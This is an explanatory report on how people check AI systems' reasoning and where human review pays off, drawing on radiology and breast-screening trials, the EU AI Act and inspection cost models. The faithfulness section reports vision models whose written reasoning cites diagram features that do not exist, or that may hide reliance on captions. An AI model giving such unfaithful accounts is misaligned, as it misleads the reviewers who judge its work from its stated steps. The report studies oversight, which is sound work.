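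Even a checker that notices an inconsistency may blame the wrong step. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, distinguish the step that introduces an error from the step where it becomes visible. Suppose a note below the clinic's chart says that recalls rose by about a tenth. A checker reading the steps in order may accept steps 1 and 2 and reject step 3, because 25% contradicts the note. But the division in step 3 is correct, and the error came from misreading the chart earlier. Training on this verdict would penalise the correct division and reward the misreading.

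The paper proves that checking each step only against what comes before it can't always reveal the earliest sign of an error. Its method also checks whether each step supports the next, breaks unclear passages into smaller pieces, and then compares earlier steps as possible sources of the error. It outperformed other checkers on several kinds of text reasoning. When an error starts with an image, even a perfect search of the text can trace it back only to step 1, and someone still has to look at the image to find out what that step should say.

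### Did the written steps produce the answer?

Reasoning steps can be correct without being faithful to how the model reached its answer. A model could take "11%" from a chart's caption, then write out a correct calculation from the bars without mentioning the caption. A reviewer who approved the steps would conclude that the model reads bar charts well, and would be surprised when it failed on a chart with no caption.

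The evidence on vision models is mostly indirect. *Perception-R1* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows a geometry problem that a small model answered correctly, although its reasoning referred to a right triangle that wasn't in the diagram. After training that rewarded only correct answers, the model again gave the right answer but cited a line that didn't exist. Neither explanation could validly have led to the answer, so the model must have guessed or used something it didn't write down. This is one example chosen to make a point, so it doesn't show how often this happens. But it fits Asadi and colleagues' finding that models can answer many questions about images without being given the images.

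A more direct test is to change one fact in the image and see whether the answer changes as it should. In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) made pairs of plots that differ in the position of one point and asked the same question about both, such as the horizontal position of the lowest point. A model gets credit only if both answers are right, so one that ignores the image and gives the same most likely answer twice scores zero. Such a test can show that the answer depends on the right part of the image, but not that the written steps describe how the model reached it.

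Rewarding accurate descriptions doesn't guarantee faithfulness either. *Beyond Where to Look* (2026) points out that such a reward improves what the model observes but doesn't make the model use those observations in its reasoning. Concept bottleneck models without a bypass avoid this problem because they can predict only from their concepts.

Checking reasoning steps is more useful for finding problems than for ruling them out. A radiologist who finds that step 1 describes a mass that isn't on the image has good reason to distrust the conclusion. But even if every step is true, the conclusion could still depend on something the model didn't mention.

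### Helping the person who checks

Because checking every step is slow, researchers have looked for ways to direct people to likely errors. In a critique, one model lists faults in another's work. In a debate, two models argue for different answers and a person decides between them. Both could save time with images, because a person can confirm an objection such as "the March bar ends at 450" at a glance. But they work only if a model notices the error, and the *MMErroR* results suggest that models often miss errors on questions they can't answer themselves. A fluent defence of a wrong answer might also persuade people, as it may have persuaded the judge models.

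A simpler aid is to highlight suspicious sentences. Kamei, Sakata and colleagues (2026), in *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization*, tested this with 12 people, who answered quiz questions about the contents of fictional company documents. Each person saw an AI-written answer, which sometimes contained planted errors, and could open the source documents. GPT-5 had marked the sentences that contradicted the documents or had no support in them. Everyone used four displays, each with different questions:

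| Display | Quiz accuracy |
|---|---|
| No highlights | 78.1% |
| One colour for all suspicious sentences | 84.4% |
| Separate colours for contradicted and unsupported sentences | 87.5% |
| Separate colours and a written explanation | 86.9% |

People ranked the display with explanations as the most useful, but it did not help them most. All three kinds of highlighting beat no highlighting. The difference between the two-colour display and the one with explanations could be due to chance, so explanations may have neither helped nor hurt. People opened the sources most often with the two-colour display (12.25 times per 20 tasks) and less often once explanations appeared (9.08 times). Some said the explanations let them answer immediately, which suggests they were reading the explanations instead of the sources.

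The highlights were unusually reliable, because GPT-5 had also written the answers and planted the errors. It flagged every contradicted or unsupported sentence, misclassified only two of them, and wrongly flagged 19 of the 501 sound sentences. In a follow-up, the researchers reversed the labels in half of the tasks. Accuracy was 78.6% on those tasks and 90.0% on the others, though the two sets used different questions, so the gap may partly reflect a difference in difficulty. The experiment used only text, and highlighting errors in a description of a mammogram would require a detector that reads mammograms well.

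Radiology departments can already use language models to proofread reports. In 2026, Shen, Wu and colleagues, in *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, gave DeepSeek-R1 100 Chinese reports containing 64 planted errors. The model found 39 of the errors without examples and 54 when its instructions included six example reports. Six radiologists who did the same task found between 33 and 60, with the trainees finding the fewest.

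The model flagged 207 of 800 real reports, and 117 of those contained a true error. RSNA's *Generative LLMs as Automatic Proofreaders of Radiology Reports* describes a more selective approach by Yifan Peng and colleagues, which flagged a report only when two models agreed. The models flagged 606 of 55,339 chest X-ray reports, and two radiologists reviewed 200 of these. Both radiologists confirmed the error in 99, and at least one did in 163. A department could therefore have people recheck about one report in a hundred and find an error in roughly half to four fifths of them. Neither result shows how many errors the models missed in the real reports.

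These proofreaders find contradictions within the text. In one report that Shen and colleagues cite, the findings describe a bone fragment in the left little finger, but the conclusion says the right. In another, a liver lesion is 1.2 centimetres in the findings and 1.2 millimetres in the conclusion. Such a proofreader could also have caught the contradiction in GPT-5's report on the over-inflated lungs.

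The model in Shen's study received only the text of each report. If the findings and the conclusion both named the wrong hand, it would have no inconsistency to flag. The most common real error it found was an "omission", meaning a finding that the radiologist described but left out of the conclusion. The model could not have detected a mass that nobody described.

### Where human labels are worth most

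Organisations that train these systems also have to decide what their experts should label. Labels on final answers are often the cheapest, but they seem to improve perception on some tasks and not others. Xiao and colleagues found no significant change in perception after training models on answers alone, but they checked only 50 problems, too few to detect a modest improvement. Chung and colleagues found fewer perception errors after the same kind of training.

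Experiments by Ye and colleagues may explain the disagreement. The researchers trained models on a standard set of geometry problems with every image replaced by a blank grey one. When tested with real images, a small model improved about half as much as it did when trained with the images, and a larger model improved nearly four fifths as much. Much of what the models learned from these problems therefore did not depend on seeing the images.

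Answer-only training can make perception worse. In two long training runs with real images, a model's accuracy on the geometry test rose from 17.5% to about 44%, but its score for reading the coordinates of named points in pairs of plots fell from 45.5% to about 41%. Someone who watched only the geometry scores would have missed this decline.

Ye and colleagues then designed problems that a model couldn't solve without using the image, such as finding the lowest of several points and reading its position. They again rewarded only the answer and its format. Accuracy on new, more crowded plots rose from 42.5% to 87.5%. Training on grey images produced almost none of this gain, and training with a caption that gave away the answer removed nearly two thirds of it. Answer labels can therefore improve a model's perception, provided that the model can't get the answer without using the image.

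When it can, labels on the description should help more. Xiao and colleagues took correct solutions from a stronger model, extracted the visual facts in them, such as the length of a line, and rewarded their own model for the share of these facts that it stated. On most tests, their model, trained on 1,442 problems, outperformed one trained on 200,000 examples. The blindfold test by Wang and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Software supplied the labels in both studies, so the value of human labels on descriptions is an inference. But Xiao and colleagues checked some of the extracted facts by hand and found 96% of them accurate, which suggests that people could review a sample of machine-written facts instead of writing them all.

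Human labels on the later reasoning steps are harder to justify than labels on the image description, because software can test much of the logic without the image. Description labels are easiest to justify where experts see better than the model and the correct answer becomes known late or never. In breast screening, a biopsy soon shows whether a recall was justified, but a missed cancer may not be found until years later. A radiologist who marks an overlooked mass on the original image gives the model a correction it could not get from an early outcome label or a check of its written logic.

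## Where do radiology services and the law place the human check?

A radiology service that installs AI has to decide which images people still read and what they see while reading. Kocak and Cuocolo (2026), in *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology*, rank the common arrangements by how much the software does without a person. The main ones put people at different checkpoints:

| What the AI does | What the person checks | What can slip through |
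|---|---|---|
| Sorts cases before anyone reads them | The image, but later or with fewer readers if the AI ranks it low | A cancer in a low-ranked case |
| Marks findings during the reading | The image and the marks together | A finding without a mark |
| Alerts the person after the reading | The image first, then the disputed region | A finding that both missed |
| Acts as one of two independent readers | The image, then any disagreement | A correct AI finding that the reviewers reject |
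| Drafts the report for signature | The text, with the image available | A finding missing from the draft |
| Clears low-risk cases alone | Only the remaining cases | Any cancer in a cleared case |

Sometimes the AI only changes the order of the queue. Kocak and Cuocolo cite a simulation in which this reordering cut the average wait for a report on a collapsed lung from 80.1 to 35.6 minutes. The longest waits could increase, presumably because a case the AI misses goes to the back of the queue.

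The best evidence comes from breast screening, where researchers have tested several arrangements on tens of thousands of women. Many European programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram independently. They settle disagreements through discussion or a third reader, and some programmes use the same step to review every case that either radiologist flagged.

### Replacing the second reader for most women

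MASAI, a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden, used AI both to sort mammograms and to mark suspicious findings for radiologists. The AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

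Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that radiologists did 44% less reading in the AI group, or about 1.1 readings per woman instead of two, and found 29% more cancers. Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, since some would never have caused harm. The final results therefore focus on interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a normal screening result and the next scheduled screening.

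Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The true effect could plausibly range from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase, though news reports described the result as a 12% reduction. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it did. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

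This is strong evidence that a service can drop the second human reading for most women if an AI sorts and marks the images. It doesn't show how much the remaining radiologist adds, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram in both groups. The trial also can't separate the effect of the marks from the effect of the sorting.

### Alerts after the reading

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites. The software tagged the least suspicious 57% of examinations as "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. For the most suspicious 1.5%, it showed nothing until the radiologist had read the images. If the radiologist saw nothing suspicious, an alert marked the region and prompted a second look.

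Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and changed their assessment after 1,077 of them. Those changes led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, so at least 9% of the alerts pointed to a cancer. Nobody yet knows how many of the rejected alerts were also correct. The German radiologists changed their assessments far more often than the veterinary radiologists in Fogliato's study, who almost never revised a first reading. The German alerts were also much rarer, appearing in fewer than 1% of examinations, which may have made them harder to dismiss.

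Radiologists recalled 1,905 women whose examinations were tagged "normal" in the AI group and found 20 cancers among the 154,891 examinations with that tag, or about one in 7,700. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if the software had cleared all these examinations without a human reading, cancer detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, compared with 17.6% in the actual study, and recalls would have been 15% lower.

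People therefore seem to add little where the AI is most confident that a mammogram is normal. But the tag may have made radiologists less careful. Radiologists in the control group, who read without the AI software, found 25 cancers among 107,164 examinations that the AI classed as normal, or about one in 4,300. The difference between the groups is barely large enough that chance is unlikely to explain it, and the groups may have differed in other ways.

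The groups were not random, because radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI software. Some used it for the "normal" cases and switched to their usual program for the rest. The researchers reweighted the data to correct for this, which gave cancer detection rates of 6.7 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it. The raw rates were 6.4 and 6.0. About six in ten of the additional cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells still confined to the milk ducts, which may never become dangerous. Some of the researchers work for Vara, the company that makes the software.

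A Dutch team tested a similar division of work on more than 40,000 past examinations, with the AI deciding alone when it was confident and radiologists reading the rest. RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) reports 38% less work for radiologists, with no change in recalls or cancers found. Like the German calculation, this was a simulation. In a real service, nobody would notice a cancer in a case the AI had cleared until the woman developed symptoms or came back for her next screening, unless the service had people read a sample of those cases.

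### When only the AI sees something

In the ScreenTrustCAD study at Capio St Göran's Hospital in Stockholm, two radiologists and an AI independently read the mammograms of more than 55,500 women. If any of them flagged a case, radiologists discussed it and decided whether to recall the woman. This design let the researchers compare several combinations of readers on the same women. Medical Xpress (2023) gives the number of cancers each combination found:

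| First readers | Cancers found |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 246 |
| Two radiologists | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 261 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 269 |

Two radiologists found 19 more cancers with the AI than without it, while one radiologist and the AI found only 8 more when a second radiologist joined them. Even with "AI alone", radiologists reviewed every case the AI flagged before recalling anyone. The study therefore shows that an AI can replace human first readers with little loss, but not that it can replace the final human check. The hospital has since replaced one of its two readers with the AI, according to the AI vendor's announcement in Imaging Technology News (2024).

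Karin Dembrower and her co-workers later examined how the discussion treated flags from different readers. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports the first two columns of figures below, and multiplying them gives the third:

| Who flagged the case | Share recalled | Share of recalled women with cancer | Share of flags that led to a cancer diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
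| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% | 0.5% |
| AI only | 4.6% | 22% | 1.0% |
| Both radiologists, not the AI | 57.2% | 2.5% | 1.4% |
| AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% | 9.7% |
| Both radiologists and the AI | 82.6% | 34.2% | 28.2% |

The radiologists recalled women flagged only by the AI a third as often as women flagged only by one radiologist. Yet the AI-only flags led to a cancer diagnosis about twice as often. They seem to have trusted the AI less than its accuracy warranted, which is the opposite of automation bias.

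The 22% is weaker evidence of this than it seems, because a panel that recalls only the most convincing AI flags will find cancer in many of them. The important number is how many cancers were among the flags the panel rejected, which takes years of follow-up to discover. Dembrower and her co-workers also point out that the AI may have flagged signs that are hard for a radiologist to see.

The British study *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) replaced the second reader with Google's AI on past mammograms from about 45,600 women. Pairs drawn from 22 experienced readers then settled the cases that needed arbitration, the NHS's term for the final review. The researchers, several of whom work for Google, had follow-up data showing which women developed cancer over the next 39 months.

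Arbitration prevented about 3,900 needless recalls. It also cleared about 117 women with cancer whom the first reader or the AI had flagged. Before arbitration, the human reader and the AI together had flagged 32% of the cancers that later appeared between screenings, about twice as many as two human readers had. After arbitration, the share fell to 9% with the AI and 6% with two human readers, so most of the AI's advantage disappeared.

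Some of these rejections were reasonable. The arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 women with cancer, and the researchers knew where the cancer was in 84 of them. In 36 of the 84, the AI had flagged the right woman but marked the wrong place, so the arbitrators had good reason to dismiss the mark. In 24, it had marked only the cancer. A final human check can therefore be very good at removing false alarms and still discard much of what the AI found and people had missed.

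*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026) describes a possible remedy from GEMINI, another British study. Two or three senior readers reviewed the cases that only the AI had flagged, and they could see its marks. They were instructed to recall women even for subtle changes that might be cancer.

### Combining two opinions

The Stockholm radiologists seem to have trusted the AI too little, while readers in the laboratory studies often followed its wrong suggestions. The same people can make both mistakes. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 radiologists estimate the probability of various conditions from chest X-rays, sometimes with an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. The study measured accuracy as agreement with the average opinion of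 five chest specialists.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Showing them its predictions moved their answers about 18% closer to the AI's, but didn't make them more accurate on average. The predictions helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and did harm when it was unsure. Clinical history, which the AI didn't have, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%.

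To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight radiologists gave to each source. The model that fitted best was approximately

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = 0.88\,\log\frac{q}{1-q} + 0.26\,\log k,$$

where $q$ is the radiologist's own probability, $p$ is the probability after seeing the AI's prediction, and $k$ is the factor by which that prediction alone would multiply the odds. Ideally both weights would be 1, but $k$ would count only what the AI adds to the radiologist's own evidence.

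Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of pneumonia at 20%, and the AI's prediction alone would multiply the odds by four. If the AI has detected something the radiologist missed, the estimate should rise to 50%. If both are responding to the same shadow, the estimate should stay at 20%. Under the model, the radiologist moves to about 30% in both situations, which is too low in the first and too high in the second.

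Agarwal and colleagues then used the AI's prediction to calculate who should decide each case of possible airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung. If a missed case cost less than about $100, the AI should decide almost every case alone. If a miss cost far more, radiologists should be involved in about half of the cases, and in most of those they should not see the AI's prediction. The AI did better alone when it was confident that there was no opacity, and radiologists did better when it was unsure. Showing radiologists the prediction would be the best choice much more often if they combined it correctly with their other evidence.

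This result supports assigning each case to either a person or the AI instead of having both judge it, but it may not apply to every system. The radiologists saw probabilities for whole X-rays, which are harder to check than a mark on a suspicious spot, and the AI dates from 2019. About 48% of the radiologists improved with its help.

### Faster reading and drafted reports

Services also buy AI to save time. EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading Without Improving Accuracy* describes a 2026 study at the Technical University of Munich. Five radiologists with one to six years' experience read the X-rays of 1,200 patients without AI and with each of four commercial systems. With AI, three of them read each case 6 to 17 seconds faster. None of the systems consistently improved accuracy, and some increased false alarms.

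Four of the five radiologists also felt more confident with AI. This is worrying because people who feel more certain without being more accurate have less reason to look again. Radiologists using some of the systems asked senior colleagues for help less often.

Drafted reports can save more time. An academic health system introduced a model that drafts X-ray reports and compared about 12,000 radiographs read using drafts with the same number read without them. Radiologists took an average of 160 seconds per report with a draft and 189 without one. Experienced radiologists then reviewed 800 radiographs and their reports without knowing which reports had started as drafts, and found no significant difference in accuracy.

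This is encouraging, but 400 reports in each group are too few to detect a small increase in serious omissions. The reviewers also judged only the finished reports, so the comparison doesn't show how many errors the drafts contained or how many the radiologists caught. Radiologists later amended 0.14% of the reports with drafts and 0.13% of the others, but those figures include only errors that someone noticed.

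### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets rules for human oversight of high-risk systems. These include AI medical devices that need outside certification under EU law, which covers most software that reads mammograms. The Act divides the duties between the provider, usually the company that develops the system, and the deployer, such as a hospital. They apply to every stage of the pipeline:

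| Stage | What the Act requires | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Raw input | Input data must be relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose (Article 26) | The deployer, as far as it controls the data |
| Intermediate representation | Overseers must be able to interpret the output correctly, with the available tools (Article 14) | The provider, through the design |
| Conclusion | Overseers must be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, and to stop the system (Article 14) | The provider, through the design |

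Article 26 also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

The original start dates were 2 August 2026 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include some biometric systems, and 2 August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Providers and deployers can find the dates that apply in the current text of the Act, since those in the 2024 version may be out of date.

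The rule on input data mainly concerns whether the data suit the system. A hospital could satisfy it with images from the right equipment and the right kinds of patients, and still attach one woman's mammogram to another's record. But unsuitable data are also a problem. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that, in a trial run of Google's system at 12 British sites, the new data differed enough from the earlier data to require a different recall threshold.

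Article 14 mentions automation bias by name and requires providers to design their systems so that overseers can remain aware of it. The Act doesn't require people to read an image before seeing the AI's answer, and it sets no minimum catch rate. It also has no comparable provision on relying on AI too little, which may have delayed the British women's diagnoses.

The strictest human check in Article 14 applies to remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on camera footage to a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. EU or national law can exempt police, border, migration and asylum authorities from this requirement as disproportionate, and these authorities are likely to be among the main users.

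The two people don't have to work for different organisations, and one of them can be the system's operator. The Act doesn't require them to compare the faces before seeing the system's conclusion, so both could be reviewing its answer instead of judging independently. Because the rule covers only matches, it protects people from false identification but doesn't help find people the system failed to recognise.

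## How can one work out where a check pays for itself?

The AI Act sets no minimum catch rate, so a hospital that can run only one or two checks has to compare the options itself. It has to estimate where errors arise, which errors each check catches, and how long each check takes.

### The value of a check

Number the stages 1 for the raw input, 2 for the intermediate representation and 3 for the conclusion. The value of a check at stage $k$, averaged over all cases, is

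$$V(k) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} e(i)\,d(k,i)\,L(i) \;-\; t(k) \;-\; f(k)\,c(k).$$

- $e(i)$ is the share of cases in which an error arises at stage $i$.
- $d(k,i)$ is the probability that a check at stage $k$ catches an error from stage $i$.
- $L(i)$ is the loss the hospital avoids by catching that error.
- $t(k)$ is the reviewing time per case.
- $f(k)$ is the share of cases the reviewer wrongly flags, and $c(k)$ is the cost of sorting out each one.

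The sum stops at $k$ because later errors haven't happened yet. Every term needs the same unit, such as seconds of a reviewer's time, so someone has to decide how many seconds a missed cancer is worth.

For AI tools that save time but let through extra errors, *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) calculates how much harm per error would cancel out the time saved, instead of choosing a value for that harm. The same method works for a check. If there are no false alarms, the break-even harm per error, measured in time, is the total reviewing time divided by the number of errors caught. A check that takes 1,000 seconds per error caught is worth doing if the average error it catches would do more harm than losing 1,000 seconds.

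Checking can also take more time than it saves if errors are rare. In Lijo's model, if a reviewer needs five minutes on average to find an error and ten minutes to repair it, and an uncaught error wastes ten hours, checking saves time only when more than about 0.85% of outputs are wrong.

### An example with 1,000 cases

In a hypothetical example, a system processes 1,000 cases and makes 10 input errors, 50 perception errors and 20 reasoning errors, with no more than one error per case.

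| Check | Seconds per case | Input errors caught | Perception errors caught | Reasoning errors caught | Total | Seconds per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw input | 5 | 8 (80%) | none | none | 8 | 625 |
| Intermediate representation | 40 | 3 (30%) | 35 (70%) | none | 38 | 1,053 |
| Conclusion | 20 | 2 (20%) | 17.5 (35%) | 12 (60%) | 31.5 | 635 |

The example assumes that an error is harder to catch the more stages it has passed through. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, found this in a chain of four language models that wrote financial reports. They planted 346 wrong figures after the first stage and asked GPT-4o to look for suspicious claims at each stage. It caught 72.0% of the errors in the first model's output and 50.9% in the final report.

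The input check takes the least time per error found, but it catches only 8 of the 80 errors. If the hospital adds the conclusion check, that check catches 20% of the 2 remaining input errors, plus 17.5 perception errors and 12 reasoning errors. Together, the two checks find 37.9 errors in 25,000 seconds, or about 660 seconds per error. The middle check alone finds almost as many but takes over four hours longer.

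The middle check would match 660 seconds per error only if the reviewer took about 25 seconds per case instead of 40. The ranking therefore depends on how quickly someone can read the middle stage. Reading a few marks with standard terms might take 25 seconds, but reading the 312 bird features discussed earlier would take most of an hour.

The two plans also catch different errors. The middle check catches twice as many perception errors as the other plan but no reasoning errors. If an input or reasoning error wastes 1,000 seconds, the middle check becomes the better choice once a perception error wastes more than about 1,850 seconds.

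False alarms add the most time per error caught to the input check, because it has so few errors to find. If each reviewer wrongly flags 2% of sound cases and each false alarm takes five minutes to resolve, the time per error caught rises from 625 to 1,368 seconds for the input check but only from 635 to 810 seconds for the conclusion check.

These figures are averages, and each additional error usually takes longer to find. Suppose another 10 seconds per case would raise the conclusion check's catch rate for perception errors from 35% to 45%. The hospital would find 5 more errors, each requiring 2,000 more seconds of checking. Anand and Singh (2026) derive a rule for this choice in *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation*. A more expensive check is worth using if the extra cost is no more than the loss from an error, times the share of items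 that arrive with an error, times the increase in the catch rate. They reduce this product slightly because the next step may spoil the item anyway. They tested the rule only on simulated data.

### What automation bias does to the ranking

If automation bias halves the conclusion check's catch rates, that check finds about 16 errors, at 1,270 seconds each. The middle check takes less time per error once the conclusion check's catch rates fall by more than 40%. In the Nottingham experiment, the catch rate for cancers the AI had missed fell from 71% to 39%, a relative drop of about 45%.

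But a reviewer at the middle stage also sees the machine's output. If bias halves those catch rates too, the middle check takes 2,105 seconds per error and is again the slower of the two. The hospital could hide the marks until the reviewer has looked at the image, but reading it unaided may take longer than 40 seconds. Bias should affect the input check least, because the auditor has no machine answer to follow.

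In Lijo's model, trusting a system too much leads to greater losses than trusting it too little. When finding an error takes five minutes on average, a reviewer who thinks the system errs ten times less often than it does spends about 12 fewer minutes on each task. Counting the extra missed errors, this reviewer has a net loss of 33.5 minutes per task, compared with about 7 for a reviewer who overestimates the error rate tenfold. These figures apply when errors are common enough that both reviewers would still do some checking.

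### Why catch rates don't multiply

If a hospital ran all three checks and the conclusion check caught 35% of the perception errors that the middle check missed, the three checks would find 61 errors. But errors that one reviewer misses are often hard to spot, so the next reviewer may miss them too. If the conclusion check caught no perception or input errors beyond those an earlier check had already caught, the total would be 55. Adding the middle check to the other two would then take 2,286 seconds per extra error found, instead of 1,722.

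Singh and Pawar's experiment shows how large the overlap can be. In a second version of their pipeline, software compared the figures with reference data after each of the first three stages. The three checks caught 75.4%, 51.7% and 10.7% of the planted errors. If they had failed independently, they would have missed only

$$0.246 \times 0.483 \times 0.893 \approx 10.6\%$$

of the errors between them. They actually missed 23.1%. The second and third checks together added only about 5 errors to the 261 that the first had caught. All three used the same matching method, so a figure in an unusual format could defeat every one of them. (Only 16.2% of the errors survived into the final reports, because some disappeared during rewriting without any check catching them.)

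Singh and Pawar conclude that designers should invest in the earliest check. That advice fits their experiment, in which they planted every error at the first stage, but it doesn't directly apply to a system that also makes mistakes at later stages. Their comparison with a single check at the end is also weak evidence, because they didn't let that check correct anything.

Repeating one check has limited value for a similar reason. Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, considers running a model several times from the same point in its reasoning to estimate how often it succeeds. If the results of any two runs have a correlation of $\rho$, then $W$ runs are worth

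$$W_{\text{eff}} = \frac{W}{1 + (W-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, ten runs are worth 3.6 independent runs, and no number of runs is worth more than five.

Multiplying the accuracies of each stage can also make a pipeline look worse than it is. *meta-pipe* (2026) describes a ten-stage system for reviewing medical studies. If each stage were right 95% of the time and all errors were independent and fatal, only 60% of its results would be right. *meta-pipe* calls this far too pessimistic, partly because people correct some errors along the way and many errors don't cause others.

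### Lessons from factories

Manufacturers have long faced the same choice of where to inspect a product on a production line. *Allocation of Screening Inspection Effort*, a 1964 paper by Lindsay and Bishop, showed that the cheapest plan is always among a limited set of extreme ones, so a manufacturer needn't consider every mixture. *The Analysis of a Simple Class of Multistage Inspection Plans* showed in 1966 that, under certain conditions, the best plan at each stage is to inspect either the whole batch or nothing.

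Inspectors also make mistakes, and Eppen and Hurst allowed for this in *Optimal Location of Inspection Stations in a Multistage Production Process* (1974). They found that inspection usually pays in one range of conditions and not in another, but that the pattern can be more complicated.

The closest match to the model above is *Inspection for Circuit Board Assembly* (Chevalier and Wein, 1997), which studied circuit boards that went through three tests in a row at a Hewlett-Packard factory. Its model included different types of defect, missed defects, false alarms, and the cost of defective boards that reached customers. The later tests could find subtler problems, but by then the cause of a defect was harder to trace. The first test was inaccurate, and about 55% of the components it rejected were good.

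The factory ran all three tests on every board. The model recommended dropping the second test for one representative type of board, dropping the first for another, and keeping only the second for a third. It predicted that these changes would cut total inspection costs, including repairs and defects that reached customers, by 20%, 6.5% and 23% respectively. Hewlett-Packard later dropped the first test for some boards. Its engineers believed this saved money but couldn't separate the model's effect from other changes.

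A hospital could likewise find that different kinds of images need different checks. But the factory models leave out automation bias, because a circuit board doesn't come with a confident explanation of why it works. Customers also report many of the defects a factory misses within the warranty period, whereas a missed cancer may stay hidden for years.

Long chains of AI reasoning also require a decision about how far apart to place checks. Li and colleagues calculate that if each step is right 95% of the time, checks can be up to 13 steps apart before an error between them becomes more likely than not. Emadi finds that even spacing is best for tracing a failure to its source if evidence of the error fades at the same rate at every step.

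In *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, Luo and Ding (2026) reach a different answer because they count the reviewer's reading time, which grows as the work gets longer. They recommend reviewing early, then at intervals that stay the same or grow. In one of their experiments, an AI built web pages in ten steps, with three reviews along the way. Pages reviewed after steps 1, 3 and 6 scored 7.7 out of 10, compared with 6.6 for pages reviewed after steps 7, 8 and 9, even though the late reviews covered more than twice as much material. Evenly spaced reviews scored 7.6, too close to the best schedule to tell the two apart. AI models played the human reviewers, so the experiment doesn't show how people would do.

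A reviewer's corrections may also improve the system. Heydari (2026), in *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems*, simulated a three-stage workflow with one expert review per period, in which reviews could improve both the expert and the AI. The best simple rule was to review the stage with the least accurate AI, and to break ties in favour of the expert who corrected the most errors. Its advantage over a fixed schedule almost vanished when the AI didn't learn. A hospital whose system doesn't learn from corrections should therefore put more weight on how many errors the reviewer fixes now. For example, an expert who fixes 90% of errors at a stage with a 25% error rate corrects more cases than one who fixes 40% of errors at a stage with a 40% error rate.

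### Checking only the uncertain cases

Inspecting everything or nothing makes sense when the items look alike beforehand. If software can flag the cases that are likely to be wrong, the hospital can send only those to a person. The Swedish screening trial did something similar, using AI scores to decide which mammograms got a second reader.

Suppose the software refers a quarter of the 1,000 cases, and these contain 60% of the input and perception errors. The middle check now takes 10,000 seconds and finds 22.8 errors, or about 439 seconds per error, the least of any check in the example. It would still match the combined checks, at 660 seconds per error, if errors were only 1.6 times as common in the referred cases as in the whole group. Better sorting can therefore reduce the middle check's time per error as much as faster reading can.

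But nobody then looks at the other 24 input and perception errors. *Jev-LiteMAS* (2026) gives a general formula for the errors missed when a cheap model screens work and passes suspicious items to a larger one. If a share $\pi$ of items are wrong and the screen flags a share $r$ of those, then $\pi(1-r)$ of all items are wrong and never reach the reviewer. Screening saves money as long as it costs less than the reviews it avoids.

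An AI's uncertainty can indicate where errors are likely. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) used AI verdicts to decide which translations of English sentences into logical formulas people should check first. With the better of two methods, the model's formulas were right 93.3% of the time when the verdict was "yes", 51.4% when it was "no" and 28.3% when it was "unsure". Starting with the unsure cases would find errors much faster than checking at random, but the errors among the "yes" cases would not be reached until the end.

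*Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, 2026) reports smaller savings from a related approach. Directing human labels to the tasks where AI was less reliable produced estimates as accurate as spreading the labels evenly, with up to 22.7% fewer labels in one test and 4.5% fewer in another. The method estimates averages rather than correcting individual cases, so it doesn't show how many harmful errors a hospital would catch.

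This kind of referral also misses the system's confident errors, so the hospital should have people read a random sample of the cases the software didn't refer.

### Measuring catch rates with seeded errors

All these calculations depend on catch rates, which few organisations have measured. *meta-pipe* requires human approval at five points, but it is not yet known whether this improves its accuracy.

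A hospital can measure a catch rate by planting known errors among real cases, much as Evans and colleagues did with cancers. The number of seeded errors it needs is about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p\,(1-p)}{m^2},$$

where $p$ is the expected catch rate, $m$ is the acceptable margin of error, and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. For a rate near 50% and a margin of 10 percentage points, this gives 96 errors. A margin of 5 points takes 384. The example has six separate catch rates, so measuring each to within 10 points would take nearly 600 seeded errors.

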